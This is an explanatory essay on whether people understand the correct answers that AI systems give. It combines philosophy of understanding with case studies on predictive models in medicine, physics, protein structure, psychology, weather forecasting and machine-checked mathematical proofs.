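# Correct answers and understood answers: accuracy, prediction and human comprehension when AI is used in science and institutions

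## What is the difference between having a correct answer and understanding it?

A person can have a correct answer, and good grounds for relying on it, without understanding why it is correct. Artificial intelligence (AI) has made this common. In chess, programs such as Stockfish and AlphaZero play better than any human, so people trust their moves. But as Jeannot observes in *The Industrialization of Research* (2026), even the strongest grandmasters cannot always explain why such a program chooses one move over another in a complicated position. A grandmaster who copies such a move into her tournament preparation has a correct answer, but if a student asks why the move is good, she can only point to the program's record.

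Scientists and doctors are increasingly in the same position as the grandmaster, but with an answer about a protein or a patient instead of a chess move. Whether this should trouble them depends partly on what understanding is, which philosophers have argued about since Plato and Aristotle. It also depends on the meanings of a few related words that people tend to use loosely.

A prediction is a claim about what will happen, or what someone will find, in a case not yet examined. An explanation answers a why-question by identifying what a fact depends on. The two can differ even in simple cases. Anyone can work out a flagpole's height from the length of its shadow and the position of the sun, but the height does not depend on the shadow.

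A process is opaque to its users when they do not or cannot follow the steps that matter to its result. Opacity is therefore relative to persons, and a tax formula may be opaque to the taxpayer but not to the clerk. A chess engine built on a neural network is more deeply opaque, because its computation runs through millions of numerical parameters that do not correspond to the concepts people use to think about chess. Reliability is how often a process gives correct answers under stated conditions, so an engine that nearly always finds the best move in ordinary chess has no established reliability in a variant with different rules. The grandmaster's trust rests on reliability alone, and philosophers dispute whether such trust needs anything more.

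### Knowing why and understanding why

Much of what people know comes from testimony. They believe it because a trusted source said so, without seeing the reasons themselves. Someone who hears from a colleague that the next train arrives at 4:15 now knows when it arrives. Understanding seems harder to pass on this way. *Knowledge, Understanding and Epistemic Value* (Pritchard, 2009) gives a much-discussed example in which a house burns down because of faulty wiring, and a parent who understands this tells a young son the cause. The boy now knows that faulty wiring caused the fire, but he has no idea how wiring could start one, and it would be odd to say that he understands why the house burned down.

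The philosopher Alison Hills makes a similar point about morality, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Understanding* (2021) summarises. Someone can accept on another person's word that giving to charity is right because we owe help to the very needy, and still have only a dim sense of how the second claim supports the first. For Hills, what this person lacks is control over the relationship between the fact and its reason. Boyd (2019), in *Group Understanding*, sets out the abilities that make up such control. A person who understands why something is so can do some or all of the following:

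- follow an explanation of it that someone else gives
- explain it in their own words
- infer the fact, or that it is probable, from the reason
- make the corresponding inference in a similar but different case
- give the right reason on hearing the fact
- give the right reason for a similar but different fact

Understanding an answer differs from merely having it mainly because understanding lets a person reason about similar cases. A child with a good memory can answer "faulty wiring" when asked why the house burned, and could learn to recite a much longer account. If he has only memorized the words, he will not foresee trouble when he hears that a neighbour's heater has a frayed cable. A car mechanic who understands engines can make sense of one she has never seen and anticipate how changing one part will affect the others. Stephen Grimm explains this ability by arguing that people who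 understand something grasp a structure of dependence, something like a map whose variables can take different values. On his view, someone who grasps this structure can say how the rest would change if one value changed, which is why "what if" questions are a natural test of understanding.

Telling someone a correct answer is often not enough to make them understand it. Linda Zagzebski's explanation is that each person has to do the "seeing" first hand. Hills appeals to a more general fact, that skills and abilities rarely pass from one person to another by word of mouth. A teacher's words can still put a student in a position to grasp something, even if they cannot guarantee it. Sometimes one word is enough. When a latecomer says "traffic", the person who was waiting understands at once, because she already knows how traffic makes people late. The same should hold for the output of an AI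 system. A bare answer may give a novice nothing but testimony, while an expert may get a good deal more from it because she can fit it into what she already knows.

Jonathan Kvanvig draws the line between knowledge and understanding differently. He thinks knowledge requires a non-accidental link between belief and the world, while understanding requires seeing how true beliefs fit together, even if the person acquired them by luck. He imagines a dyslexic reader of an error-filled book on the Comanche who happens to misread every error as a truth and so comes to understand the subject. Pritchard finds this too generous. He thinks a person must get the explanation from a source that is in fact good, though it may be pure luck that she consulted that source rather than one of the misleading ones around it. On Pritchard's view, a fluent explanation from an AI system that is true only by chance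 would not give its reader understanding, however well its parts fit together.

These accounts deal mostly with single facts. For theories, Henk de Regt offers a different test, which goes back to de Regt and Dieks's *A Contextual Approach to Scientific Understanding* (2003). A theory is intelligible to scientists if they can recognise its "qualitatively characteristic consequences" without performing exact calculations, in the wording given by the Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of de Regt's book *Understanding Scientific Understanding* (2017). For example, someone who pictures a gas as particles striking the walls of a sealed can will see, without any equations, that heating the can raises the pressure. Scientists understand a phenomenon when they have an explanation of it that rests on an intelligible theory, fits the observations and does not contradict itself. Intelligibility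 depends on the skills of the people using the theory, so the same theory can be intelligible to one community but not to another.

The reviewer objects that a just-so story, a neat tale invented to fit the facts, seems able to meet all of these conditions. The objection has some force, and it is a reason to independently check anything that feels like understanding. De Regt's criterion is still useful for thinking about AI. People usually find out what a large neural network implies by running it, which is close to the opposite of seeing its consequences without calculation. But de Regt offers the criterion as a sufficient condition, not a necessary one. A model that fails it may be intelligible in some other way, and its users may acquire new skills.

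Foreseeing consequences is a kind of prediction, which raises the question of whether predicting well is the same as understanding. *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding* treats the range and precision of a person's predictions as a rough measure of their understanding, but as one criterion among others. A person may be able to predict how an object will behave without being able to put that knowledge into words, and in science other people need it stated.

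### Whether understanding is only more knowledge

Some philosophers argue that understanding is just a kind of knowledge. Grimm (2006), in *Is Understanding A Species Of Knowledge?*, reported that philosophers of science generally held this view, while nearly every major epistemologist who had thought hard about it rejected it. Grimm sided with the philosophers of science. Kareem Khalifa has since defended a minimal version, on which understanding why something is so means knowing a correct explanation of it. Khalifa does not deny that understanding involves abilities but calls them "especially unspecial", since scientists already use them whenever they test rival explanations and discard the bad ones.

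Sliwa (2015), in *Understanding and Knowing*, argues that the burned house example fails because the parent and child don't know the same things about the fire. The parent already knew that cables can fray and throw sparks, that some people burn their houses for the insurance money, and that others fall asleep holding a cigarette. The news about the wiring therefore rules out several specific causes for the parent. For the child, it may rule out little more than that somebody lit the fire on purpose, so the child learns less from the same sentence. On this view, better understanding is simply more knowledge, and there is no need to posit an extra mental act called "grasping".

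If the child has no idea what faulty wiring could be, then on Sliwa's account he does not know why the house burned down either. He knows only that a certain sentence about it is true. Sliwa also appeals to ordinary speech. It sounds contradictory to say that a doctor understands why a drug is effective but does not know why it is effective, which is a problem for the view that understanding can exist without knowledge. Palmira, in *Defending Nonreductionism About Understanding*, replies that knowledge is neither necessary nor sufficient for understanding, and the dispute remains open.

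Part of the disagreement may come from treating understanding as all or nothing. Bradford Skow notes that someone can know that litmus paper turned red because it touched acid but not understand why it turned red. Grimm worries that if understanding always required knowing the underlying mechanism, most everyday understanding would not count. People understand why their eyes water when they chop onions, but few could describe the chemistry. Sliwa's view, that people in such cases have some understanding but not much, seems the most natural.

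For a person who has an AI system's answer, the disagreement mainly affects what they would need in order to understand it. Both sides agree that the boy lacks something, and both would ask him questions to find out how much. If Sliwa is right, he needs more facts, and a system could eventually bring him to understand by supplying enough of them in a form he could take in. If Hills is right, he could have all the facts and still lack the ability to use them, so he would need practice. On either view, to understand something is to grasp why it is so, and a person shows this by explaining it, answering "what if" questions about it and applying it to new cases.

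### The system, the answer and the world

When people complain that nobody understands an AI system's answer, they may mean that nobody understands how the system works, why this particular output is correct, or the part of the world that the output is about. People discussing AI easily confuse these three meanings, but a single chess position is enough to show how they differ.

Suppose a chess engine sacrifices its queen, and the reason becomes clear only nine moves later. The programmer who wrote the engine can explain how it generates moves and replies, how its network scores the resulting positions and how it picks the best line. But she is a poor player and has no idea why the sacrifice wins. A beginner who has never thought about software goes through the position with a friend and sees that the sacrifice draws away the one piece that was preventing checkmate. He now understands why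 the move is correct and can say that it would fail if a second piece guarded the same square, but he could not explain the right move in any other position. A trainer who has taught chess for thirty years understands the game far better than either of them, but she knows nothing about neural networks and cannot work out the purpose of this move when she first sees it.

The programmer knows why the engine played the move, while the beginner knows why the move is good. The engine played it because it had the highest score. The move is good because a piece had to leave its post, which would be true even if computers had never existed. In empirical subjects, understanding why an answer is correct is more closely tied to understanding the world than it is in chess, since it is hard to explain why a diagnosis is correct without knowing something about the disease. But a doctor can still see why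 a patient's symptoms point to a disease while knowing little about how the disease develops.

John Greco distinguishes the object of understanding from its vehicle, the means by which people understand it. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, a map of Midtown Manhattan is normally a vehicle for understanding the layout of the streets. Similarly, a driver looks at the fuel gauge to learn how much fuel is left. The driver could study the gauge itself, but that is a different inquiry and rarely a necessary one. The output of an AI system is usually a vehicle too. Research into the system's inner workings is like studying the gauge, and it may or may not help anyone understand the subject of the output.

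### Understanding that a group holds

No single person understands every part of a modern airliner, but it would be strange to conclude that nobody understands how airliners work. Boyd asks what it takes for a group to understand something, and one of his examples suggests that it isn't enough for most of its members to understand it. Two historians each know part of the truth about the fall of Rome. One blames barbarian invasions and the other blames corruption, and in the example both causes were at work and either would have been enough. Each historian understands something about the fall, but the pair does not, because each rejects the other's account and they cannot offer a consistent explanation together.

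The opposite case matters more for science. Boyd models group understanding on cases like four friends hauling a man out of a river on a rope that none of them could hold alone. A group grasps why something is so when the fact and the reasons for it are represented somewhere within the group, and its members rely on one another, each recognising that they contribute to a shared goal none could reach alone. In a well-run repair shop, the engine specialist may know little about brakes. But if a combined fault in the brakes and the alignment causes an odd noise, specialists who talk to one another can trace the cause, explain it to the owner and recognise it next time. Equally skilled mechanics at a rival shop, who barely communicate, may get rid of the noise without the shop being able to explain what caused it.

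For a group to understand something, its members must rely on one another. If one of the friends at the river is a bodybuilder who could pull the man out alone, the others add nothing, and only he has a grip on the rope. Similarly, when one student does all of a class project, that student understands the material but the group does not. Boyd is writing about human groups, but the point is easy to extend to a research team whose AI system does all the intellectual work. The people on such a team could all take part in the project without understanding its results, either individually or as a group.

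Boyd limits the idea by holding that a group's state cannot be completely independent of its members' states. In *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It* (2026), computer scientist Hoda Heidari and philosopher Aydin Mohseni argue that group understanding becomes empty if no member needs to grasp anything. They therefore require the grasp to be distributed among human members, and the community as a whole to be able to check and contest it. This is more than Boyd requires. In the good repair shop, the specialists trust each other's work, while the rival shop's constant double-checking counts against that shop. Such trust is harmless as long as someone in the shop understands the brakes.

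### Verified findings and understood findings

Heidari and Mohseni also distinguish verified findings from understood ones. A verified finding is a claim whose correctness someone has checked by methods the community accepts. The check may be the authors' own validation, an independent replication, or formal verification, in which a program checks every step of a proof written in a language such as Lean. Verification does not establish truth. Replication shows that a result is robust. Formal verification shows that a formal statement follows from its premises, but people still have to trust the checking program and make sure that the statement expresses what they meant. An understood finding is a verified finding that members of the community can also explain, defend and contest.

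Medicine has long used treatments that are merely verified. Doctors gave general anaesthetics for more than a century without a complete account of how they work, and they still prescribe lithium without one. A machine-checked proof is also merely verified if no mathematician can yet explain its key ideas. The medical cases also show that whether the label applies depends on the question. Doctors can answer many "what if" questions about lithium, such as what happens if the dose is too high, but they can't say exactly how it steadies a patient's mood.

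A finding counts as understood only if it has also been verified, so a persuasive theory that fails its tests does not qualify, however many people can explain it. Reliability describes how a process performs overall, so an answer from a reliable source still has to be checked individually before it counts as verified. A chess engine's record gives people a reason to trust its moves in general, but a player who works through every defence to a queen sacrifice has checked that particular move.

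## How can a system predict well without capturing how the thing works?

Statisticians were arguing about prediction and explanation long before large neural networks. In 2001 Leo Breiman described two cultures among them. Researchers in the data modelling culture write down an equation for how nature might have produced the data, estimate its coefficients and treat them as facts about the world. Those in the algorithmic culture leave the process unknown and judge a method by how well it predicts cases it has not seen. Breiman thought his colleagues drew far too many conclusions about nature from equations whose predictions they had never properly tested.

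Breiman also saw that accuracy is rarely enough to determine which model to believe. With 30 candidate variables, there are about 140,000 ways to choose five for an equation, and several of the resulting equations may predict almost equally well while differing on which variables are important. Breiman called this the Rashomon effect, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event.

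Science has since moved towards the algorithmic culture. In *From inference to prediction*, Méndez Isla, Larivière and Kozlowski (2026) searched the titles and abstracts of publications from 1990 to 2025 for 255 machine learning techniques and found 4.9 million that named at least one. Predictive methods such as deep neural networks are displacing ones that are easier to interpret, even in the health and social sciences, where researchers have traditionally wanted to see how a model reaches its result. The study shows the trend in techniques more clearly than the trend in aims, because it infers a paper's purpose from the technique it names. For example, it counts a paper that uses logistic regression only to forecast hospital deaths as seeking an explanation.

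### Why a false model can predict better than the true one

One might expect the true model of a process to give the best predictions. In *To Explain or to Predict?* (2010), the statistician Galit Shmueli used a standard formula to show why it often doesn't:

expected error = noise + bias² + variance

Here the error is the average squared difference between prediction and outcome. Noise is the part of the outcome that no model could predict. Bias is how far off the predictions would be on average if someone refitted the model to many fresh samples, and variance is how much they would vary from sample to sample. A researcher who wants an explanation tries to remove bias, because a biased model misdescribes the process. A forecaster cares only about the total error, and may accept some bias in exchange for a larger cut in variance.

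Suppose that a field's yield depends on rainfall, a soil mineral and luck. Rainfall and the mineral are independent, and each is scaled to have a mean of zero and a variance of one. Luck adds noise with a variance of 4, the mineral's true coefficient is 0.3, and a farmer has data from 25 fields. Each estimated coefficient adds roughly the noise variance divided by the number of fields, 4/25 = 0.16, to the squared prediction error. Leaving out the mineral avoids that 0.16 but adds a squared bias of 0.3² = 0.09.

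| Model | Noise | Squared bias | Variance | Expected error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rainfall and mineral | 4 | 0 | 0.32 | 4.32 |
| Rainfall only | 4 | 0.09 | 0.16 | 4.25 |

With 25 fields, the model that leaves out the mineral predicts slightly better, even though it is false, because the farmer can't measure the mineral's small effect accurately enough for including it to improve the predictions. The true model becomes the better predictor above about 44 fields, where 4 divided by the number of fields drops below 0.09. With 100 fields, the true model has an expected error of 4.08, compared with 4.13 for the false one.

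The difference is small either way, so a farmer who only wants to know how much storage to rent can ignore the mineral. But if the farmer uses the smaller model to decide whether to buy the mineral, they will conclude that it does nothing.

### Patterns that fail when someone acts on them

More data solves the farmer's problem, but it would not have solved the one that the computer scientist Rich Caruana and colleagues describe in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015). In the 1990s, Caruana worked on a project to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. The most accurate model was a neural network. Given one patient who died and one who survived, it ranked the one who died as higher risk 86% of the time, compared with 77% for logistic regression.

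Another team on the project used the same data to train a system that produced readable rules, and one of its rules was that asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of death. Doctors knew that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. They also knew that the data suggested the opposite because hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where the treatment worked so well that these patients died less often than the rest.

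The rule correctly described how often patients with asthma died under the care they were already getting, but the hospitals needed to know how often they would die if sent home. Testing the model on more patients from the same hospitals could not have revealed the difference, because those patients had been through intensive care too. More records would only have given a more precise estimate of the wrong quantity. The researchers caught the problem before anyone used the network on patients. They chose logistic regression instead, because the network had presumably learned the asthma pattern as well and nobody could tell what else it had learned.

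A predictive pattern may also have nothing to do with medicine. Ratti's *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026) discusses shortcuts, in which a system achieves high accuracy by using features of the data unrelated to what it is supposed to detect. For example, a network might sort scans into cancer and non-cancer by non-medical information in the image, such as a mark left by the scanner at a cancer clinic. The asthma pattern would hold for as long as hospitals kept treating asthma patients the same way, but a scanner mark stops working as soon as the network gets images from another clinic, even if treatment stays the same.

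### Orbits without gravity

The data in both medical cases were misleading, but a network can also miss the underlying law when its data are clean, plentiful and generated by that law. Planetary motion is a good test because of its history. Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses with the sun at one focus, which let him predict their positions very well, but he could not explain why they move this way. Isaac Newton later derived the ellipses from a law of gravity that also applies to tides and falling apples.

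In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a neural network could go on its own from predicting planets' orbits, as Kepler did, to finding the laws that explain them, as Newton did. They used Newton's laws to simulate 10 million solar systems and trained a 109-million-parameter transformer, the kind of network that underlies chatbots, to predict each planet's next position. On solar systems it had not seen, its predictions had an R² above 0.9999, where 1 means that they account for all of the variation.

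The team then tested the network on new tasks. In Newtonian mechanics, a planet's future depends on its state, meaning the masses, relative positions and relative velocities. They retrained copies of the network on 100 small datasets, each with 100 examples whose correct answers were simple functions of this state. If the network had organised what it learned around the state, the copies should have given similar answers for planets in similar states. Instead, they often gave different answers for nearly identical states and similar answers for very different ones.

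They also trained it to predict the force of gravity, using thousands of solar systems, and then applied symbolic regression, a search for the formula that best fits a set of numbers, to its answers. Newton's law makes the force proportional to the product of the two masses divided by the square of the distance between them. The search returned a different formula for each of five samples, and three of the formulas did not include distance. In one, the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)), where *m*₁ is one of the masses. With a very simple method that had access to the true state, the search returned Newton's law all five times, so the task was feasible.

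An experiment with the board game Othello suggests how this can happen. Vafa and colleagues trained several networks on records of games until nearly all of their predicted moves were legal. When the team retrained the networks to reconstruct the board, the boards often contained errors, but a wrong board frequently allowed the same legal moves as the right one. Training on the next move rewards a network only for distinctions that affect the next move. The network can ignore the rest of the board without predicting moves any worse, but the omission matters if it is later given a task that depends on those details.

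The team also tried a version of the force problem on three general language models, including OpenAI's o3, and most of the answers were poor. The test was small, covering five solar systems with ten known values for each, and the team did not tell the models in the prompt that the numbers were forces. Newer models have since replaced the ones tested.

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced part of the original failure to how the network received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin an arbitrary code, so at the start of training the network represented two neighbouring positions as no more alike than two distant ones. It had to learn which positions were close together, and only partly succeeded. Without accurate distances, it was unlikely to find a force that depends on distance.

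Liu and colleagues gave their networks the coordinates directly and added some noise during training so that small errors would not build up. The networks predicted simpler simulated orbits well, but whether they came closer to Kepler's ellipses or Newton's force depended on how many past positions they received. When a network received 100, the researchers could read the dimensions of the ellipse from its internal activity almost perfectly (R² of about 0.998), but the force only roughly (about 0.9). When it received only the last two, they could read the force at 0.999 and the ellipse at about 0.9.

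The network that used more points also made better predictions. Fitting an ellipse to a hundred points averages out their errors, while an error in either point distorts a force calculated from only two. There is a similar tradeoff here to the one with the farmer's smaller model, in that the method that handles noise best explains less, although Kepler's account is not false in the way that the farmer's model is.

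The study is a limited guide to discovery, since the researchers had to know about Newton's force already to search the networks for it. Their suggestion that a force-based network would cope better with unfamiliar situations is a conjecture. But *From Kepler to Newton* does show that a failure like the one Vafa and colleagues found can depend on design choices, so such a failure doesn't establish that transformers are incapable of representing physical laws.

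*Do Tabular Foundation Models Know Physics?* (2026) reports that general-purpose networks for tables of numbers fill in missing physical data well but show no sign of using the dimensions of the quantities. Any physics student uses dimensions to reject a formula that adds a length to a time.

### Molecules that stay in a ruined pocket

We can predict where Mars will be without a neural network, but drug designers use predictive models because they don't already know the answer. Many drugs are small molecules, or ligands, that work by binding to a pocket on a protein. Co-folding models, such as Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 3, predict the protein's shape and the ligand's position together. On one standard benchmark, AlphaFold 3 placed about 81% of ligands within 2 ångströms (roughly the width of an atom) of their true position, compared with 38% for the best earlier deep-learning method.

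If a model gets such results by following the physics, its predictions should change when the physics does. Masters, Mahmoud and Lill (2025), in *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics*, tested this on AlphaFold 3 and three similar models. Their main example was a protein called CDK2, which binds ATP, the molecule that cells use to carry energy. ATP has a negative charge, and positively charged parts of the pocket help to hold it. The researchers altered the 11 amino acids that touch it in three ways:

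- They replaced all of them with glycine, the smallest amino acid, which removes nearly everything that held the ligand.
- They replaced all of them with phenylalanine, which is bulky and should fill the pocket.
- They replaced each one with an amino acid of very different size and polarity.

After the glycine change, all four models still put ATP in the same place. After the phenylalanine change, some moved it, but two left it entirely inside the blocked pocket, and several predicted structures had overlapping atoms. The team then made the same kinds of change to 285 protein-ligand pairs and ran AlphaFold 3 on them. More than half of the ligands it had originally placed correctly stayed where they were.

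Masters and colleagues also ran physics simulations to check what should have happened to ATP. In the simulations, ATP was in its pocket 61% of the time in the original protein, 42% after the glycine change, and 0% after each of the other two changes. The glycine predictions are therefore less absurd than they look, since ATP can apparently still sit in the emptied pocket much of the time. The predictions for the other two changes are much stronger evidence that the models were not accounting for the forces between atoms.

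They seem to rely heavily on evolution instead. AlphaFold receives a list of related proteins from other species, and positions in the chain that tend to change together across species are probably in contact. Masters and colleagues point out that a search for relatives will very likely return the same ones after a few amino acids are altered, so the model receives much the same evidence and gives much the same answer. When Feldman and Skolnick (2026), in *AlphaInterp*, removed the relatives for 400 proteins, the average score for AlphaFold 3's predicted shapes fell from 0.94 to 0.54, where 1 is a perfect match with experiment.

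Feldman, Brogi and Skolnick (2026) made much larger changes in *Adversarial Sequence Mutations in AlphaFold and ESMFold Reveal Nonphysical Structural Invariance*. They replaced up to 40% of a protein's amino acids, choosing replacements expected to do the most damage, and for proteins with a single chain AlphaFold 3 on average still predicted the same overall fold. They compared each prediction with the model's own prediction before the changes, and nobody knows the true shape of most of the altered proteins. But they included 15 proteins that experiments have shown to switch between folds, and changing the parts responsible for the switch made little difference to the predictions.

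Researchers still dispute how much this matters for drug design. In *Evaluating generalization in protein–ligand cofolding methods*, Škrinjar, Eberhardt and colleagues (2026) tested four models on 2,600 protein-ligand structures released after the models' training data cutoff. Accuracy fell steadily as the structures became less similar to those in the training data. A newer model, Boltz-2, was trained on more than 25,000 additional structures, which made more of the test cases familiar but did not seem to help with the unfamiliar ones. Adding physical constraints to an older model, Boltz-1, removed most of the impossible structures, such as those with overlapping atoms, but did not improve its accuracy on unfamiliar cases, so a physically plausible prediction can still be wrong.

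The most favourable evidence comes from *Large-scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across hundreds of Mac1–ligand complexes* (Kim, Correy and colleagues, 2026). The study compared predictions with unpublished experimental structures of ligands bound to a coronavirus protein, 489 of which were good enough to use. AlphaFold 3 and another co-folding model, Chai-1, placed about 70% of the ligands correctly, and Boltz-2 placed 53%. A conventional docking program, which scores positions with approximate physics, placed 40%. AlphaFold 3's accuracy had no meaningful relation to how closely a ligand resembled the molecules in its training data.

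These two studies conflict less than they seem to. Kim and colleagues measured how chemically similar the ligands were, whereas Škrinjar and colleagues measured whether a similar ligand had sat in a similar pocket in a similar way. The coronavirus protein was already familiar, with up to 326 of the laboratory's earlier molecules in public databases, and a chemically new molecule may still bind in a way already seen. The models also missed most cases in which the protein changed shape to fit the ligand. AlphaFold 3 predicted 4 of 19 changes of one kind and none of 20 of another. For complexes of proteins and peptides (short chains of amino acids), *Molecular docking versus co-folding for protein–peptide pose prediction* found that co-folding models did much worse on cases with no close match in their training data. A docking program beat them on those cases, although it had the advantage of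 starting with proteins already in the right shape.

Most plausibly, these models have learned some physics and also rely on their training data. Hasyim (2026), in *What Do Co-Folding Models Learn?*, developed a way to sample the full range of shapes that Boltz-2 can produce, including rare ones. He found physically reasonable movements, along with a bias towards the crystal structures near the model's training data.

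### Answers learned from the format of a test

A model can also do well on a test by learning how the test is put together. Critics say this happened with Centaur, a model of human behaviour that Marcel Binz and colleagues introduced in July 2025 in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*. Binz and colleagues argued that psychology has too many narrow theories, such as prospect theory, which offers insight into how people make choices but not into how they learn or plan. To build Centaur, they further trained an existing language model on written records of 160 psychological experiments. It predicted the choices of new participants better than specialised models did in almost every experiment.

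In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, Liu and Ding (2025) suspected that the AI model Centaur was picking up statistical cues without understanding its tasks. In one test, described in SciTechDaily's *Did Scientists Overestimate AI's Ability to Think Like Humans?*, they replaced the task description with the instruction "Please choose option A." Anyone who understood this would choose A every time, but Centaur kept giving the answers that had been correct for the original task. In Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?*, Ding compared Centaur to an overprepared student who has learned tricks for guessing the answers. If the same tricks work on the exam as on the practice questions, nobody can detect the problem from the student's mark.

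The test is good evidence that Centaur does not follow instructions as a human participant would, but weaker evidence that it merely memorised patterns. Its developers trained it to continue records of what people did, and those records often include a participant's earlier choices. A system trained this way might well give more weight to a long run of choices than to one odd sentence at the top.

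Some evidence also suggests that Centaur captures more than the next answer. In the two-step task, a standard experiment, a first choice usually leads to one of two places, where a second choice may earn a reward. Some people repeat whichever first choice last came before a reward, while others work out which first choice usually leads to the better place. According to *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026), when Centaur plays through the task by itself, it shows about the same mix of the two strategies as people, yet it has no explicit mechanism for the planning that the second strategy requires.

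That absence leads to a different objection, which would stand even if Centaur had chosen option A every time. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) argues that Centaur models behaviour but not cognition, because it proposes no mechanism for how people think, and that it would probably fit any data with enough statistical regularity, human or not. Other critics told Science (2025) that Centaur can recall far more digits than people can and respond with superhuman reaction times. If so, its good predictions elsewhere do not show that it produces answers the way people do. A psychologist could still use it to guess the result of a familiar experiment, but would have less reason to trust its guess about a new kind of experiment, and little reason to treat it as a theory of the mind.

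### When a missing mechanism matters

Many decisions require only a prediction. *Prediction Policy Problems* (Kleinberg et al., 2015) contrasts someone who sees clouds and is deciding whether to take an umbrella with someone who faces a drought and is deciding whether to pay for a rain dance. The first person needs to know only how likely rain is, because carrying an umbrella doesn't affect the weather, while the second needs to know whether dancing causes rain. A model that predicts well without capturing the mechanism can be a good guide for decisions like the first, as long as new cases resemble the old ones.

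Much of what biologists do with AlphaFold is of the umbrella kind. They want to know the shape of a protein that already exists in nature, and its evolutionary relatives provide evidence because related proteins usually have similar shapes. Laboratories routinely use the predictions to plan experiments and to help work out structures from X-ray data, and in both cases the experiment can reveal a mistake in the prediction. The predictions have also been useful in drug discovery. Kim and colleagues cite studies in which searches based on AlphaFold 2's predicted structures found new ligands about as well as searches based on experimental structures.

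A protein's relatives reveal much less about the effect of a mutation if none of them has undergone it. *Towards Accurate Prediction of Mutation-Induced Changes in Protein Structure* (2026) compared predicted and measured changes in shape and found that both AlphaFold 3 and Boltz-2 had limited accuracy, particularly for the mutations that disturb a protein most. People designing new proteins face the same difficulty, as do people trying to learn whether a patient's mutation is harmful.

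Weather forecasting is probably the best case for prediction without a mechanism. In 2023 Google DeepMind published GraphCast, a neural network trained on 39 years of weather records. It produced a ten-day forecast in under a minute and beat the leading European physics-based forecast on about 90% of 1,380 measures, without solving the equations of air flow. Weather suits this approach because a forecast doesn't change the weather, and forecasters find out within days whether it was right. They also lose little understanding, because meteorologists already know the physics. GraphCast depends on that physics indirectly, since its training records came from a physics-based model that filled the gaps between observations.

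Predictions can still fail in conditions that the records do not contain. In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* (2025), Sun and colleagues removed all category 3 to 5 tropical cyclones from the training data of FourCastNet, an AI weather model. The retrained model underestimated category 5 storms, which is more dangerous than overestimating them. Versions trained on strong storms in some oceans but not others did better, with some success in forecasting category 5 storms in an ocean where their training data had none.

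## Can a theorem be proved when nobody knows why it is true?

In mathematics, people can be almost certain that an answer is correct and still have no idea why. A valid proof covers every case of a theorem, and a computer can now check the proof down to its smallest step. A proved theorem therefore can't fail on a new case, whereas a weather model that has been right for years can fail on a storm unlike any in its records.

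In August, Tao (2026) warned in *Mathematics in the Age of AI* that a major result might soon have a verified proof that no human understood well enough to explain. Three months later, mathematicians had such a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, then the most famous open problem in mathematics.

### Four colours and a computer

Mathematicians had a milder version of this argument fifty years ago. The four-colour theorem states that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two regions sharing a border have the same colour. Alfred Kempe published a proof in 1879, and mathematicians accepted it for eleven years before Percy Heawood found a mistake.

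Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four colour theorem in 1976. They supposed that some maps need five colours and considered the smallest such map. They then drew up a list of more than 1,400 arrangements of regions, at least one of which this map would have to contain. For each arrangement, a computer confirmed that if four colours were enough for a certain smaller map, they were enough for the whole map. The smallest map that needs five colours therefore cannot exist. People could easily follow this strategy, but the computer took more than a thousand hours to work through the cases, and nobody could check them all by hand.

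The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko objected in 1979 that mathematicians had always been able to survey a proof, meaning read it from beginning to end and see that it works. Anyone who believed Appel and Haken was relying partly on evidence that a machine had run correctly, much as a physicist relies on an instrument. Tymoczko concluded that accepting the theorem changed what "proof" meant. Another philosopher, Paul Teller, replied that people need to survey a proof to check it, but that this doesn't make surveyability part of what a proof is.

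In 2005, Georges Gonthier addressed the doubts about the program by producing a formal proof. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, defines this as a proof that has been checked exhaustively, in practice by a computer, at the level of the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Gonthier's work made the theorem about as certain as anything in mathematics, but the proof still relied on the long list of cases.

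The mathematician William Thurston wrote in 1994 that the dispute arose because people wanted a proof they could understand, and that few of them had doubted the theorem. In the same essay, he judged mathematicians' success by whether their work "enables people to understand and think more clearly and effectively about math", a standard that Tao quotes.

### The Riemann hypothesis and the proof of 20 November

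The hypothesis is about the zeta function, which begins as a simple sum:

ζ(*s*) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

At *s* = 2 the terms add up to π²/6, or about 1.645. The sum does not mention prime numbers, but Dunn (2026), in *The Riemann Hypothesis, drawn*, explains how Leonhard Euler connected the two. Every whole number is a product of primes in exactly one way, so the sum equals a product with one factor for each prime:

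ζ(*s*) = 1/(1 − 2⁻ˢ) × 1/(1 − 3⁻ˢ) × 1/(1 − 5⁻ˢ) × …

Mathematicians extend the function to complex numbers, which have a real and an imaginary part, and ask where it equals zero. It equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, which they call the trivial zeros. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann proposed that all the other zeros have a real part of ½.

Maier (2026) writes in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that if the hypothesis is true, mathematicians have the best possible bound on how far the count of primes can stray from its expected value. For example, a standard formula predicts about 78,627 primes below one million, and there are actually 78,498. The hypothesis implies that the error for primes up to *x* never grows much faster than the square root of *x*. A generalised version extends the hypothesis to the zeros of a family of related functions, the Dirichlet *L*-functions, which mathematicians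 use to study narrower groups of primes such as those ending in 7.

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, posted a four-page note announcing that he and the company's model Claude had proved both versions. According to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, his attempts to get Claude to write a readable account had produced more than 250,000 pages, so he released the proof only as code in Lean. Alpöge had supplied the analogy that guided the search, but Claude did much of the rest. He said he had not yet mastered much of the mathematics involved.

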